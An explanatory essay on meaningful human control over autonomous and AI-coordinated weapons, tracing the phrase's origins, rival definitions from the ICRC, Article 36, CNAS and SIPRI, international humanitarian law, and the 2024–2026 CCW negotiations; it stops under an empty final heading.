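# Meaningful human control over AI-coordinated weapons, from air defence to fortified frontiers

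## Weapons that select their own targets, and why control over them is disputed

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (uses force against) targets without a human carrying out those steps. Navies have had such weapons since about 1980, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. Better sensors and software now let armed forces use similar weapons against more kinds of target, in places where civilians may be present. Governments have argued for more than a decade about what people must still do themselves.

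Meaningful human control (MHC) is one name for the principle that people should keep enough knowledge, authority and time to make the real decisions about using force. Its exact content is disputed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, reported after its *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that government experts broadly agreed on keeping "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, but were less clear about what those words involved. The dispute matters more where one network links many sensors and weapons along a frontier, as NATO plans for its eastern flank.

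### From detection to strike

When a vehicle approaches a closed border at night, a radar or heat sensor picks it up (detection). A person or a machine works out that it is an armoured carrier and not a farm lorry (identification), and chooses it from everything else in view as the thing to strike (selection). The next step is to decide whether striking this vehicle, here and now, is lawful and worth doing. If it is, a weapon fires (engagement), and a final check establishes whether the vehicle is out of action or needs a second shot (assessment). Military staffs divide the sequence into more steps. For targets that turn up at short notice, these are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess, as Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

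Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre cannon that protects warships against missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defences, can run almost the whole sequence alone. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, then checks for a kill, and the Navy first installed it in 1980, on the USS Coral Sea. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles, so its 1,550-round magazine lasts about twenty seconds in continuous fire.

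The decision to attack is hard to attribute to the weapon alone, because people may make some or all of it in advance. Phalanx carries out a decision that people made earlier, when they settled what would count as a threat and switched the gun on. Sari uses two Israeli weapons to show how people and machines can divide the decision. Harpy is a loitering munition, an unmanned aircraft that circles over an area and then dives into its target. A crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. People have judged in advance that active enemy radars are lawful targets, compiled the library and set how close a match must be. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, can compare the picture from its seeker with learned representations of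 target types. Here the machine makes more of the decision, because it classifies targets by visible features that are only a proxy for the legally relevant ones.

With both weapons, people choose the category of target and the machine finds a particular target within it, a step Sari calls individuation. It matters because a commander may be right that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets and still not know whether the object a sensor has just found is a launcher or a civilian van.

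### A definition by function

A weapon doesn't need to be intelligent to select its own targets. The ICRC's position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defines autonomous weapons by what happens after activation. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or sound, and the weapon applies force when the readings fit a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. Phalanx meets this definition, and so does even a simple landmine. A remotely piloted drone that attacks a vehicle chosen by its pilot does not, though it can carry far more advanced software that navigates and keeps it locked on to the vehicle.

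Other definitions are similar. In *Target profiles* (2020), Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, proposed defining the subject by the technological process rather than the physical form. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Sari (2026) quotes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise refers to a system that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The characterization that states agreed at the United Nations in September 2026 also depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers meant it for, as the chair of the talks explained in a session that the United Nations transcribed.

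Whoever activates the mine, the gun or the loitering munition does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. Most of the legal problems come from this gap in the user's knowledge.

A definition this broad also covers weapons that few governments want to give up. The ICRC accepts this and judges whether a weapon is tolerable by the conditions of its use. It reports that most autonomous weapons in service today fire at missiles, radars or warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out. Many stay in one place, and almost all have an operator who watches them and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. Armies used them far more freely, and in 1997, after two rounds of partial restrictions, most states decided to ban anti-personnel mines outright.

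### What AI coordination adds

"AI-coordinated" refers to software at a headquarters, which has far more sensors and computing power than a single weapon. The software combines reports from many sensors, ranks the targets it finds and matches them to weapons. If a radar, a thermal camera and a drone all register the armoured carrier at the border, the software merges the three reports into one track, labels it, places it third on a list of threats and proposes the battery best placed to hit it. Staff officers have always done this work. NATO doctrine, as Sari quotes it, describes targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and "matching the appropriate response to them". Machine learning makes it possible to process many data streams in real time.

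Software that only advises is a decision-support system, and the ICRC leaves it out of its definition of an autonomous weapon. Sari draws the same distinction because such software does not apply force itself. In a network, the difference can be a single setting that determines whether a ranked list of targets goes to an officer who must select each one, to an officer who can only stop an attack already under way, or straight to the gun. Even when an officer must select each target, if they see only what the software has merged, labelled and ranked, the software has done most of the identifying and much of the selecting, though no weapon on the network meets the functional definition.

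### Three rules for every attack

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, apply to every strike, whether a person or a machine selects the target.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A weapon set to strike the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may also hit similar trucks full of families fleeing towards the crossing.
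- Proportionality: attackers may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Knocking out one supply lorry does not justify shelling the queue of refugees beside it.
- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, keep civilian harm to a minimum and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a bus will clear the road in two minutes and the tank will still be in range, the gunners wait.

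The rules on attacks also apply to a country defending its own border. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets them out, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence".

The rules depend on someone making a judgement, and lawyers disagree about when that has to happen if the machine picks the target. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because no person judges anything after that. On this view, the commander must be satisfied on activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. Nobody could do that for a weapon roaming a city for a week; it is feasible only under tight limits on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians. Such limits suit tanks and warships, whose legal status hardly changes,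 but not people. A wounded fighter can pass from lawful target to protected person within seconds, and a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look the same to a sensor as a soldier about to aim one.

Sari thinks this cannot be quite right. The duty to verify applies to the particular object about to be hit, and at activation the weapon has not yet selected one. The ICRC also insists that attackers keep gathering information during an attack as far as feasible. If the attack starts at activation, a weapon that selects its own targets has to gather that information itself. Taken strictly, a rule that only people may make legal assessments would outlaw every autonomous weapon, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

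Sari's own solution is to design the system to comply with the law after activation, and he acknowledges that each way of doing this has a drawback. The system can hand the choice back to a person, which slows everything down. It can make the assessment itself, though by wide agreement current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it can break off whenever civilians or their property might be affected, which makes it less useful. Sari's argument seems logically stronger. In practice, the two positions lead to nearly the same result when the target is a missile or a tank and no civilians are nearby, because a judgement made in advance about a category of target is then unlikely to be wrong in an individual case. The results differ once trucks, people on foot or towns come into the area.

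Governments have debated whether these rules suffice under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The parties decide by consensus, so individual countries can block a proposal that many others support, as Anews points out.

### Why people want control, and why armies want automation

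Unlawful harm is the most concrete worry. Besides the problems with trucks and surrendering soldiers, the ICRC points to software that keeps learning after activation, swarms whose joint behaviour nobody can predict with certainty, and enemies who will hack or deceive the sensors. It regards using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand, predict or explain as no better than firing blind. The United States has argued the opposite. *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), its statement for the CCW talks, lists more accurate and reliable strikes on a commander's intended target among the uses of autonomy. That is a fair point about guidance, where a person has already picked the target. The statement lists weapons activated with no specific target in mind separately, and for these it raises the question of when a commander may lawfully rely on a machine's assessment.

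Another fear is that nobody will be answerable for an attack. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, told the CCW talks in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that responsibility and accountability are only possible with meaningful human control. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the states in the CCW's expert group concluded in 2019 that states and individuals remain responsible at all times. That is clear in principle but hard to apply when a commander activated an approved weapon in good faith and could not have foreseen what it hit. A court might well find that the commander did nothing wrong, and the question of responsibility would then pass to engineers and procurement officials who were nowhere near the attack.

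The third worry is about dignity. Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, objects to substituting sensor, software and machine processes for human decisions about life and death. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, a summary of the ICRC's discussions on ethics, lists the loss of human dignity alongside the loss of human agency and the erosion of moral responsibility. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon, since it concerns how people are killed and covers enemy soldiers as much as civilians. It has little force against a gun that shoots at missiles. Consistent with this difference, the ICRC proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons aimed at people and restricting those aimed at objects.

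The first military argument against requiring human confirmation is speed. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last six kilometres in twenty seconds, and a crew that had to confirm each step would spend most of that time confirming. For this reason, Sari calls putting a person back into the cycle "operationally self-defeating". Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* replies that armed forces may need to design and use such systems at human speed, which is easier to accept against a slow column of vehicles than against a missile.

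The next reason is the volume of work. An attacker who sends a hundred cheap drones at once can present more targets than a human crew can assess individually, and a long frontier adds to the number of screens that someone has to watch. The last reason is that a post without a crew puts fewer soldiers at risk. This is a strong argument for removing people from the forward position but a weaker one for letting the machine choose targets, because an operator in a bunker fifty kilometres back can select every target by hand and be just as safe, as long as the enemy has not jammed the link and there are enough operators.

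## Where "meaningful human control" came from and what it has been taken to mean

An operator who approves every strike controls the weapon in an obvious sense, but her approval adds very little if she has no time to check what the software proposes, or nothing to check it against. People who ask for "meaningful" human control want to distinguish approval like this from approval based on a real check. The phrase came out of a dispute over British policy.

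### A British promise

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". That was hard to reconcile with a doctrine note the Ministry of Defence had issued in 2011. In the note, the ministry imagined an unmanned aircraft that would search an area for a type of target and report what it found to a supervisor, who would decide whether to attack. It wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval, would be "only a small technical step" and "entirely legal", provided the system properly assessed the rules of war. It expected artificial intelligence good enough for that in less than 15 years. Those 15 years are nearly over, and Sari reports wide agreement that machines still cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

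This mismatch is the starting point of Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a primer by Horowitz and Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, credits that paper with the first use of the phrase. Article 36 published the paper and a press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), on 23 April 2013, while hosting the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

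Nobody expects a weapon to operate without a person having set some parameters for its mission, so a promise of "human control" rules out nothing by itself. Article 36 therefore asked for three things. First, the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the aim of the mission, why a particular object has come up as a target, and the immediate and longer-term effects the weapon will have there. The officer looking at an armoured carrier on a border road, for example, must know what else is on the road and why the software picked out this vehicle. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

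All of this applied to each individual attack, which could cover several objects, such as the vehicles of a single column. But if the weapon then moved on to other attacks, each of which needed its own assessment of the target and the surroundings, Article 36 no longer counted the control as meaningful. It noted that the case for the lawful use of naval anti-missile guns, which it did not ask navies to scrap, rests on the operator understanding what the sensors react to and controlling where and for how long the guns run. It worried that, because no one had written down how tight those conditions must be, they could loosen a little with every new weapon.

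Article 36 wanted a new rule of international law because, in its view, existing law does not expressly require control over every attack. It also argued, more fundamentally, that law depends on human judgement and choice. No formula determines how much civilian harm is excessive, so commanders have to make a moral judgement. The law draws its authority from people who choose to comply when they could have done otherwise, and a machine that cannot choose to break a rule is not choosing to comply when it follows one. British ministers thought a treaty unnecessary because they held that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, and they had no plans to call for a ban.

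Horowitz and Scharre found the same split among later writers. Some treat meaningful human control as a principle for designing and using weapons that helps people comply with existing law. Others, whom the primer calls maximalist, treat it as an additional requirement, so a weapon that obeyed every existing rule would still be illegal without it. The argument from choice supports the maximalists, and better software would not refute it. It is less helpful for deciding how much choice is enough. A commander who sets a gun to fire only at missiles and switches it on for an hour has also chosen to comply with the law, but earlier and in more general terms than a soldier who aims a rifle.

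### How the phrase spread, and what it lost on the way

States first discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW in May 2014, and meaningful human control was already a major theme. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were repeating the phrase without the words "over individual attacks", which were its most precise part. The shortened phrase could mean control over the weapon system, over its critical functions (roughly, selecting and striking targets), or over each attack. Someone can easily have one kind of control without another. A ship's captain who can switch off an automatic gun at any moment controls the weapon, but may have no say in what it fires at in the next ten seconds.

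Some supporters meanwhile made the requirement much stricter. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that some of Article 36's staff belonged to, told the May 2014 meeting that commanders need "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place they are attacking, and must notice and respond to any changes there since they planned the attack. ICRAC also wanted active mental participation, enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and a way to quickly suspend or abort the attack.

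Campaigners also used the phrase to define the weapons they wanted to ban. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". Under that definition, a government that thinks its border guns are under meaningful human control can support the ban and keep the guns.

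Governments have mostly agreed that human control matters, but have avoided the stricter versions of "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini report in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that some CCW states explicitly endorsed the requirement, while most delegations stressed the importance of human control in their speeches and working papers. In 2019 the CCW's expert group affirmed 11 guiding principles, which refer to human responsibility, "human–machine interaction" and a responsible chain of human command and control. The group added that the type and degree of interaction needed further clarification, a question Article 36 had put to the British government six years earlier.

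### How much the user has to know

Horowitz and Scharre tried to settle how much a person must know before using a weapon by looking at what soldiers already do. A squad entering a building may have fractions of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and another computer guides the missile. A bomber crew may attack a fixed target that lawyers, staff officers and commanders approved earlier, without having identified it themselves. At least 30 countries have defensive weapons that fire on their own at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft while a person watches.

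The authors judge that people control the weapon in all these cases, and they contrast them with a man in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a gun, a human being has fired it, but he knows nothing about what he is shooting at or why. From this they derive three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that the operators have effective control over its use.

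This is a much easier standard than ICRAC's. Nobody needs the whole picture, since a pilot may rely on the people who chose the target, as long as each person answers for his or her own part. Existing practice was also almost bound to meet the standard, because the standard was drawn from that practice. CNAS (2015) acknowledged this to the CCW that April, saying that the components helped explain how people control non-autonomous weapons. It took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

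What counts as sufficient information also depends on when the law requires the assessment, and the ICRC and Sari disagree about that. The primer's second component doesn't specify whether the assessment is due when the weapon is activated or when it has found its target, so two governments could both accept the component and go on operating very different weapons.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for CCW delegates, Roff and Moyes (2016) argue that the user should understand the outcomes to seek and avoid, the technology, and the context in which it will operate. They add that this is only possible if the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, because an operator can't understand a system that behaves differently each time or whose reasoning is hidden. Predictability also depends on the setting. A sensor that reliably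 picks out tanks in an empty desert may be unpredictable among the combine harvesters of a farming district.

### One judgement for each attack

Roff, then at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Moyes, who ran Article 36, put most weight on human control over each individual attack. They read Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which imposes precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", as requiring people to use their judgement for each one. They conclude that control must exist at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone must make a legal judgement. A general's campaign plan or a minister's directive doesn't meet this requirement. A weapon also may not move from one attack to the next unless a person has judged the new attack separately and ordered the weapon to proceed.

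Everything then depends on where one attack ends and another begins, which the law doesn't define in practical terms. Roff and Moyes accept that a single attack can involve several strikes on several objects, but they call it an open question how far apart the objects may be and how long the attack may last. Suppose a brigade commander orders a network to destroy any armoured vehicle that enters a 40-kilometre sector during the next week. If that is one attack, a single decision covers it, though she can know very little about the situation in which the last shot will be fired. Roff and Moyes expect autonomy to broaden the concept of an attack in this way, and they want the control requirement to counteract that. This seems to be the best reason for having the requirement in addition to existing law, because rules on attacks constrain users only weakly if they can enlarge the attack until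 one decision covers everything.

Horowitz and Scharre leave open the level at which humans should exercise control. They point out that commanders who write the rules of engagement, officers who order particular attacks, and engineers who design weapons that can be used lawfully all exercise a kind of control. Roff and Moyes agree that control involves all these stages. They describe three layers: design, acquisition and training before a war; the attack itself; and accountability afterwards. But they don't accept control before a war as a substitute for control over the attack.

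Accountability depends on control. International law can hold commanders responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but only if they had "effective control" over those subordinates. A commander who never had control may therefore escape liability. Roff and Moyes would avoid this by treating the weapon as a tool and the person as its user, with strict liability, recklessness or dereliction of duty as possible ways to fill any remaining gap. Roff has compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. If a trained animal does damage, its handler may have neglected his duty to train and care for it properly. The comparison helps with negligence, but less with cases where the handler did everything right and the animal still attacked the wrong person.

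### Limits that do some of the controlling

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) instead approach control by identifying what makes a weapon's effects uncertain and restricting it. They start from the fact that the user does not know exactly which object will trigger a strike, or when and where. In their view, a user must have "reasonable certainty about the effects" of the weapon where it will operate, and must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. Three kinds of measure help to achieve this.

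Some controls apply to the weapon: what types of target it may strike, how narrow the target profile is, how far it may travel, how long it stays active, what munitions it carries, and whether it shuts down if it leaves its area or malfunctions. Others apply to the environment, such as fences, warnings, exclusion zones, or using the weapon only where there are no civilians. A third kind applies to human–machine interaction, and includes a person supervising the weapon and being able to veto a strike or switch the weapon off.

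A border gun might fire only at tracked armoured vehicles, inside a marked strip two kilometres deep, and for six hours at a time. Soldiers might first fence the strip and check that the last farm is empty. An officer might watch a camera feed with a stop switch within reach. Each measure reduces the chance of an unintended strike and can partly compensate for weakness in another. When a ship faces many incoming missiles, people cannot supervise fast enough, so Boulanin and colleagues would tighten the limits on the weapon and its surroundings. If the enemy might jam the link to the operator, the weapon needs a narrow target profile and a fail-safe that work without the link.

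The authors held a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 to examine invented but realistic cases on land, at sea and in the air, varying the target, the sensors and the presence of civilians. No single combination of measures suited every case. They found that live supervision might be unnecessary against vehicles and other objects in some narrow circumstances, but thought some form of supervision or direct human control would probably always be needed against people. They expect most situations to call for all three kinds of measure.

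Two of their warnings limit how far a military can trade one measure for another. The first is that a fence does not relieve the user of the duty to judge distinction, proportionality and precautions. The second is that careful design cannot replace control at the point of use. They also doubt that human approval always amounts to human control. If an officer merely rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, the system may be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

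In its position of 12 May 2021, the ICRC turned this analysis into proposed law. It recommended prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and restricting all others through a combination of limits on types of target, on duration, area and scale, and on situations of use, along with requirements for effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation. The position doesn't use the word "meaningful", but it says the limits on duration, area and scale are there "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". Article 36 had named a principle and asked governments to define it, whereas the ICRC proposed specific measures and treated control as their intended result. The ICRC (2026) repeated this structure in March 2026 when it called for a new international instrument.

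| Definition | What the user must know | When someone decides | Power to intervene | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Target area, reason for each proposed target, aim, effects | At the start of each individual attack | Not among the three requirements | Those who assess the information and carry out the attack |
| ICRAC | Everything relevant in the target area, including changes | After deliberating on the target, and again if things change | Rapid suspension or abort | Not among its three standards |
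| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough to ensure the action is lawful | Consciously, before using the weapon; level left open | No recall needed after launch | An identifiable person who decides on force |
| Roff and Moyes | Outcome sought, technology, context | Attack by attack, while the information is still relevant | Timely, by a person, a process or another system | The people in control, and the organisations behind the system |
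| Boulanin and colleagues | Enough for reasonable certainty about effects | In the specific attack | Usually needed; other limits may replace it in narrow cases | Rests on the user's own judgement and intent |
| ICRC (2021) | Enough to understand, predict and explain the effects | In relation to a specific attack | Supervision, timely intervention, deactivation | No separate requirement |

The definitions differ least on knowledge, where only ICRAC asks for near-complete awareness, and most on intervention. Horowitz and Scharre accept a missile that nobody can call back. Roff and Moyes want a means of timely intervention, though they allow another machine to intervene when the weapon acts faster than people can, and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. Counting a machine stopping a machine as human control is a little odd, unless a person has decided beforehand when the weapon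 should be stopped.

### Judgment or control

The United States has used a different phrase. Its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people treat the two phrases as meaning the same thing. In 2014, Article 36 itself listed "appropriate" and "human judgement" among terms for the same or similar concepts. Boulanin and colleagues say that at some level all the competing terms express a desire to keep a human element in the use of force.

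In some cases a person can exercise judgement without having control, or the reverse. She can finish making a judgement before anything happens, whereas control is a relation between a person and events, and it may lapse while the events are still going on. Suppose a commander studies the intelligence, concludes that every active radar in a valley belongs to the enemy, and launches a loitering munition that will hunt there for three hours. She has used her judgement, but if the link fails after ten minutes and the weapon has no fail-safe, she has no control over the remaining two hours and fifty minutes. The man with the light bulb controls whether the gun fires, because he could refuse to press the button, but he exercises no judgement about the target.

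The words "appropriate levels" matter at least as much as the word "judgment". The appropriate level may vary with the weapon and the situation, and the phrase does not specify the stage at which a person must judge. A government could have people exercise that judgment when they design the weapon or write the rules of engagement, which Roff and Moyes would not accept as control over an attack. But the directive also prescribes specific measures, which Horowitz and Scharre list: safeties in hardware and software, realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, interfaces that trained operators can understand, procedures for switching functions on and off, time constraints, protection against tampering and hacking, and training. Most of these are controls in the ordinary sense. An American weapon built to the full list might well satisfy much of the SIPRI and ICRC scheme.

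There is a fair case for preferring "judgment", since the rules on attacks require the people who plan and decide on them to make assessments, and no rule has ever required that a weapon be steerable after launch. The case for "control" is that an assessment can go out of date, and the longer the weapon searches, the less the original judgment has to do with the object it finally strikes. The choice of word makes very little difference for a shot that lands within a minute, but for a weapon that stays active all night, it determines whether someone must still be able to intervene hours after launch. This may be why the ICRC and the joint report both call for judgment and control together.

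British wording from the same period shows that "control" can also be interpreted broadly. In March 2013 Lord Astor wrote that no planned "offensive" systems would be able to attack targets without involving a human in the command decision-making process. That statement does not cover defensive guns, and a human is still "involved" in the command decision if a senior officer orders the deployment and a machine does the rest. The title of the working paper Britain submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018 applied "human control" to weapon development as well as to targeting. Taken that broadly, control is about as flexible on timing as the American "levels" of judgment.

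### Is the phrase too vague to bind anyone?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase would be a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase", and that it could do harm by seeming to resolve questions it leaves open. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* says that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". The table supports these criticisms. A gun that shoots down missiles in twenty seconds passes Horowitz and Scharre's own test but would almost certainly fail ICRAC's demand for time to deliberate about the target. A navy therefore could not work out whether it may use the gun from a treaty that contained only the words "meaningful human control".

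Article 36 (2016) replied that it had always presented "meaningful human control" as an approach for structuring debate, and had never meant the words to be enough on their own. Roff and Moyes say that diplomats who fix on "meaningful" misread its purpose, which is to show that governments still have to decide what form of control they require. This is a reasonable defence of a slogan at the start of a negotiation, but it becomes less convincing every year that governments leave the question undecided, because a state can meanwhile endorse the words without committing to any form of control.

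A stronger reply is that the law already contains terms like this. The proportionality rule sets no number for "excessive" civilian harm, yet lawyers, courts and staff officers argue about it and sometimes find that a commander got it wrong. Simply requiring compliance with existing law is open-ended too, because nobody has fixed the boundaries of an "attack". If vagueness is no objection to proportionality, it can't be a sufficient objection to meaningful human control. However, decades of manuals, training and argument have helped clarify proportionality, whereas control over autonomous weapons has no comparable history. Many of the relevant decisions will also be in classified software.

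Others have tried to make the concept testable. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes assessing any system by time, geography and discernment. The limits in the SIPRI and ICRC report are easier still to test, since an inspector can check whether a weapon shuts down after six hours or will fire outside its strip. It is harder to check whether the officer understood the system or gave any thought to her consent. Roff and Moyes concede that how much predictability, information or accountability is "sufficient" remains a political choice. The objection therefore seems right about the phrase on its own but mostly wrong when a list of limits is attached, though some governments will stop agreeing once it is.

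### Does it ask more of autonomous weapons than of artillery or missiles?

Horowitz and Scharre also object to double standards. Soldiers have lacked a perfect live view of the target area "since at least the invention of the catapult", and nobody can stop a thrown stone in mid-air. Even among modern missiles, only some can be aborted or redirected after launch. They argue that a definition strict enough to rule out slings describes a kind of control that has hardly ever existed in war, and so cannot explain what is new about autonomy. They add that states won't adopt a rule against weapons they have used for decades without controversy.

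This objection is persuasive against ICRAC's version but much weaker against Article 36's, which requires adequate information and a positive action but not an abort switch. Horowitz and Scharre themselves prefer "adequate" to "full" awareness.

It also matters what the user of a weapon doesn't know when firing it. A gun crew that fires at a crossroads has chosen the crossroads, and if the shell takes forty seconds to arrive, the crew is ignorant only of what may happen there in that time. Someone who sends a loitering munition to search a hundred square kilometres for two hours doesn't know which object it will strike, where, or when, and that uncertainty can last 180 times as long. Asking this user to keep watching, or to be able to call the weapon back, makes up for knowledge that the gun crew had before it fired. The pilot with the long-range missile is in a similar position to the gun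 crew, because he has picked the target aircraft even though a computer steers the missile.

Malfunctions also differ, and the primer itself provides this argument against its objection. A faulty shell lands in the wrong place once, while a faulty autonomous weapon could, in theory, go on to select and attack many wrong targets. The size of that possible error is the reason for stricter safeguards, which don't imply any special dislike of machines. Roff and Moyes also leave open whether current practice should set the standard for the future, since people already have only limited control over some weapons in service.

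If the reason for stricter demands is how much the user doesn't know, they can't apply only to weapons that look like robots. Some artillery shells carry sensors and search for a vehicle themselves at the end of their flight, and the ICRC counts these sensor-fused munitions as autonomous weapons. They search a small area briefly, so a modest limit may be enough. A shell that could search for an hour would need the same restrictions as a drone that could do the same.

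## The wording states agreed at the United Nations, 2024 to 2026

From 2024 to 2026, governments in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) tried to put the human role and a list of concrete limits into a single text. Their mandate was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding beforehand whether the instrument would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft called the "rolling text" as governments' positions changed. When the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the agreed phrase was "control and human judgement". The word "meaningful" had dropped out well before then. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the final session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

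The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a set of speech-recognition transcripts of that session. The UN warns that they are not official records, and they contain obvious transcription errors, so this section paraphrases the delegates' arguments.

### The draft of December 2025

According to Digital Watch, an early version of the rolling text, from 8 November 2024, would have prohibited states from using lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS, the CCW's term) that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), with a status date of 18 December, no longer contains this ban. It states that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, in particular IHL.

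The 2024 wording made human control a separate requirement, as the writers Horowitz and Scharre called maximalist had wanted. The December wording makes control a means of complying with other rules, so a government that has complied with them some other way can argue that it did nothing wrong.

"Context-appropriate" left the amount of control as open as "appropriate levels" did in the American directive. The five measures that followed were more specific, but they were worded only as steps states "should" take. Several resemble the controls that the SIPRI and ICRC researchers had listed in 2020, such as limits on targets, hours and area, and a way to switch the weapon off. The draft also called for a responsible chain of command, a limit on the number of engagements a weapon could carry out alone, and human involvement in any significant change to its mission.

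The December draft also prohibited the use of LAWS if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". This is close to the reasonable certainty about effects that the same researchers had asked for.

### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft characterized a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon could meet this definition even if its target parameters had been set in advance. By the summer of 2026 the definition had become paragraph 25, which excluded systems when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. This would exclude, for example, a fire-and-forget missile launched at an aircraft the pilot had chosen.

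Delegates spent much of 31 August and the following morning on this exception, because a broad reading of "group" could exempt a great many weapons. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would mean that a person had determined each target. It feared that "specific group of targets" could allow a machine to pick out individual targets from a broader category. Ireland shared Brazil's concern that an operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates. Brazil therefore wanted the exception to depend on the moment or circumstances of the engagement as well.

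Israel objected that the essential question was who determined the target and that the exact moment did not matter, according to the United Nations transcript for 1 September. Singapore pointed out that nobody can determine the circumstances of an engagement, because the weather may change and the enemy may do something unexpected, so an attacker can only take into account the circumstances it anticipates. China noted that weapons triggered by their targets have existed since the First World War. Their operators never know the moment of engagement, so a condition about the moment would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition.

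Norway understood the exception to cover one enemy vehicle with a known licence plate, or a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road, even if nobody had singled out each tank. In its view, three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not qualify as a group, and neither would "enemy vehicles", which is only a trait that many objects share.

On the afternoon of 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted the report, the chair read an understanding of paragraph 25 into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. A government therefore cannot take a weapon out of the definition by arguing that it designed the weapon for something else, or that autonomy is not its primary function. The group had considered proposals along those lines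 and not adopted them. This understanding also made the dispute over whether to add "with lethal force" much less important, because a weapon that can kill stays within the definition even when it only wrecks equipment.

The chair then explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people name only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system is a LAWS. Suppose a drone crew at a frontier sees a column of armoured carriers and assigns it to a salvo of munitions, which divide the vehicles among themselves. On the chair's reading, the exception covers this case but not an order to strike any armoured vehicle that enters the border strip, however carefully staff officers described such vehicles.

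The explanation did not address the concern about time. A column that an officer identified at noon may include ambulances by dusk, and the officer will still have determined the group. A weapon outside the definition is still subject to the law, as Denmark had observed, but any extra safeguards in the report would not apply to it. When the chair invited comments, no delegation contested his reading. Only Türkiye asked to speak, and it called the characterization descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

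### Why the words changed places

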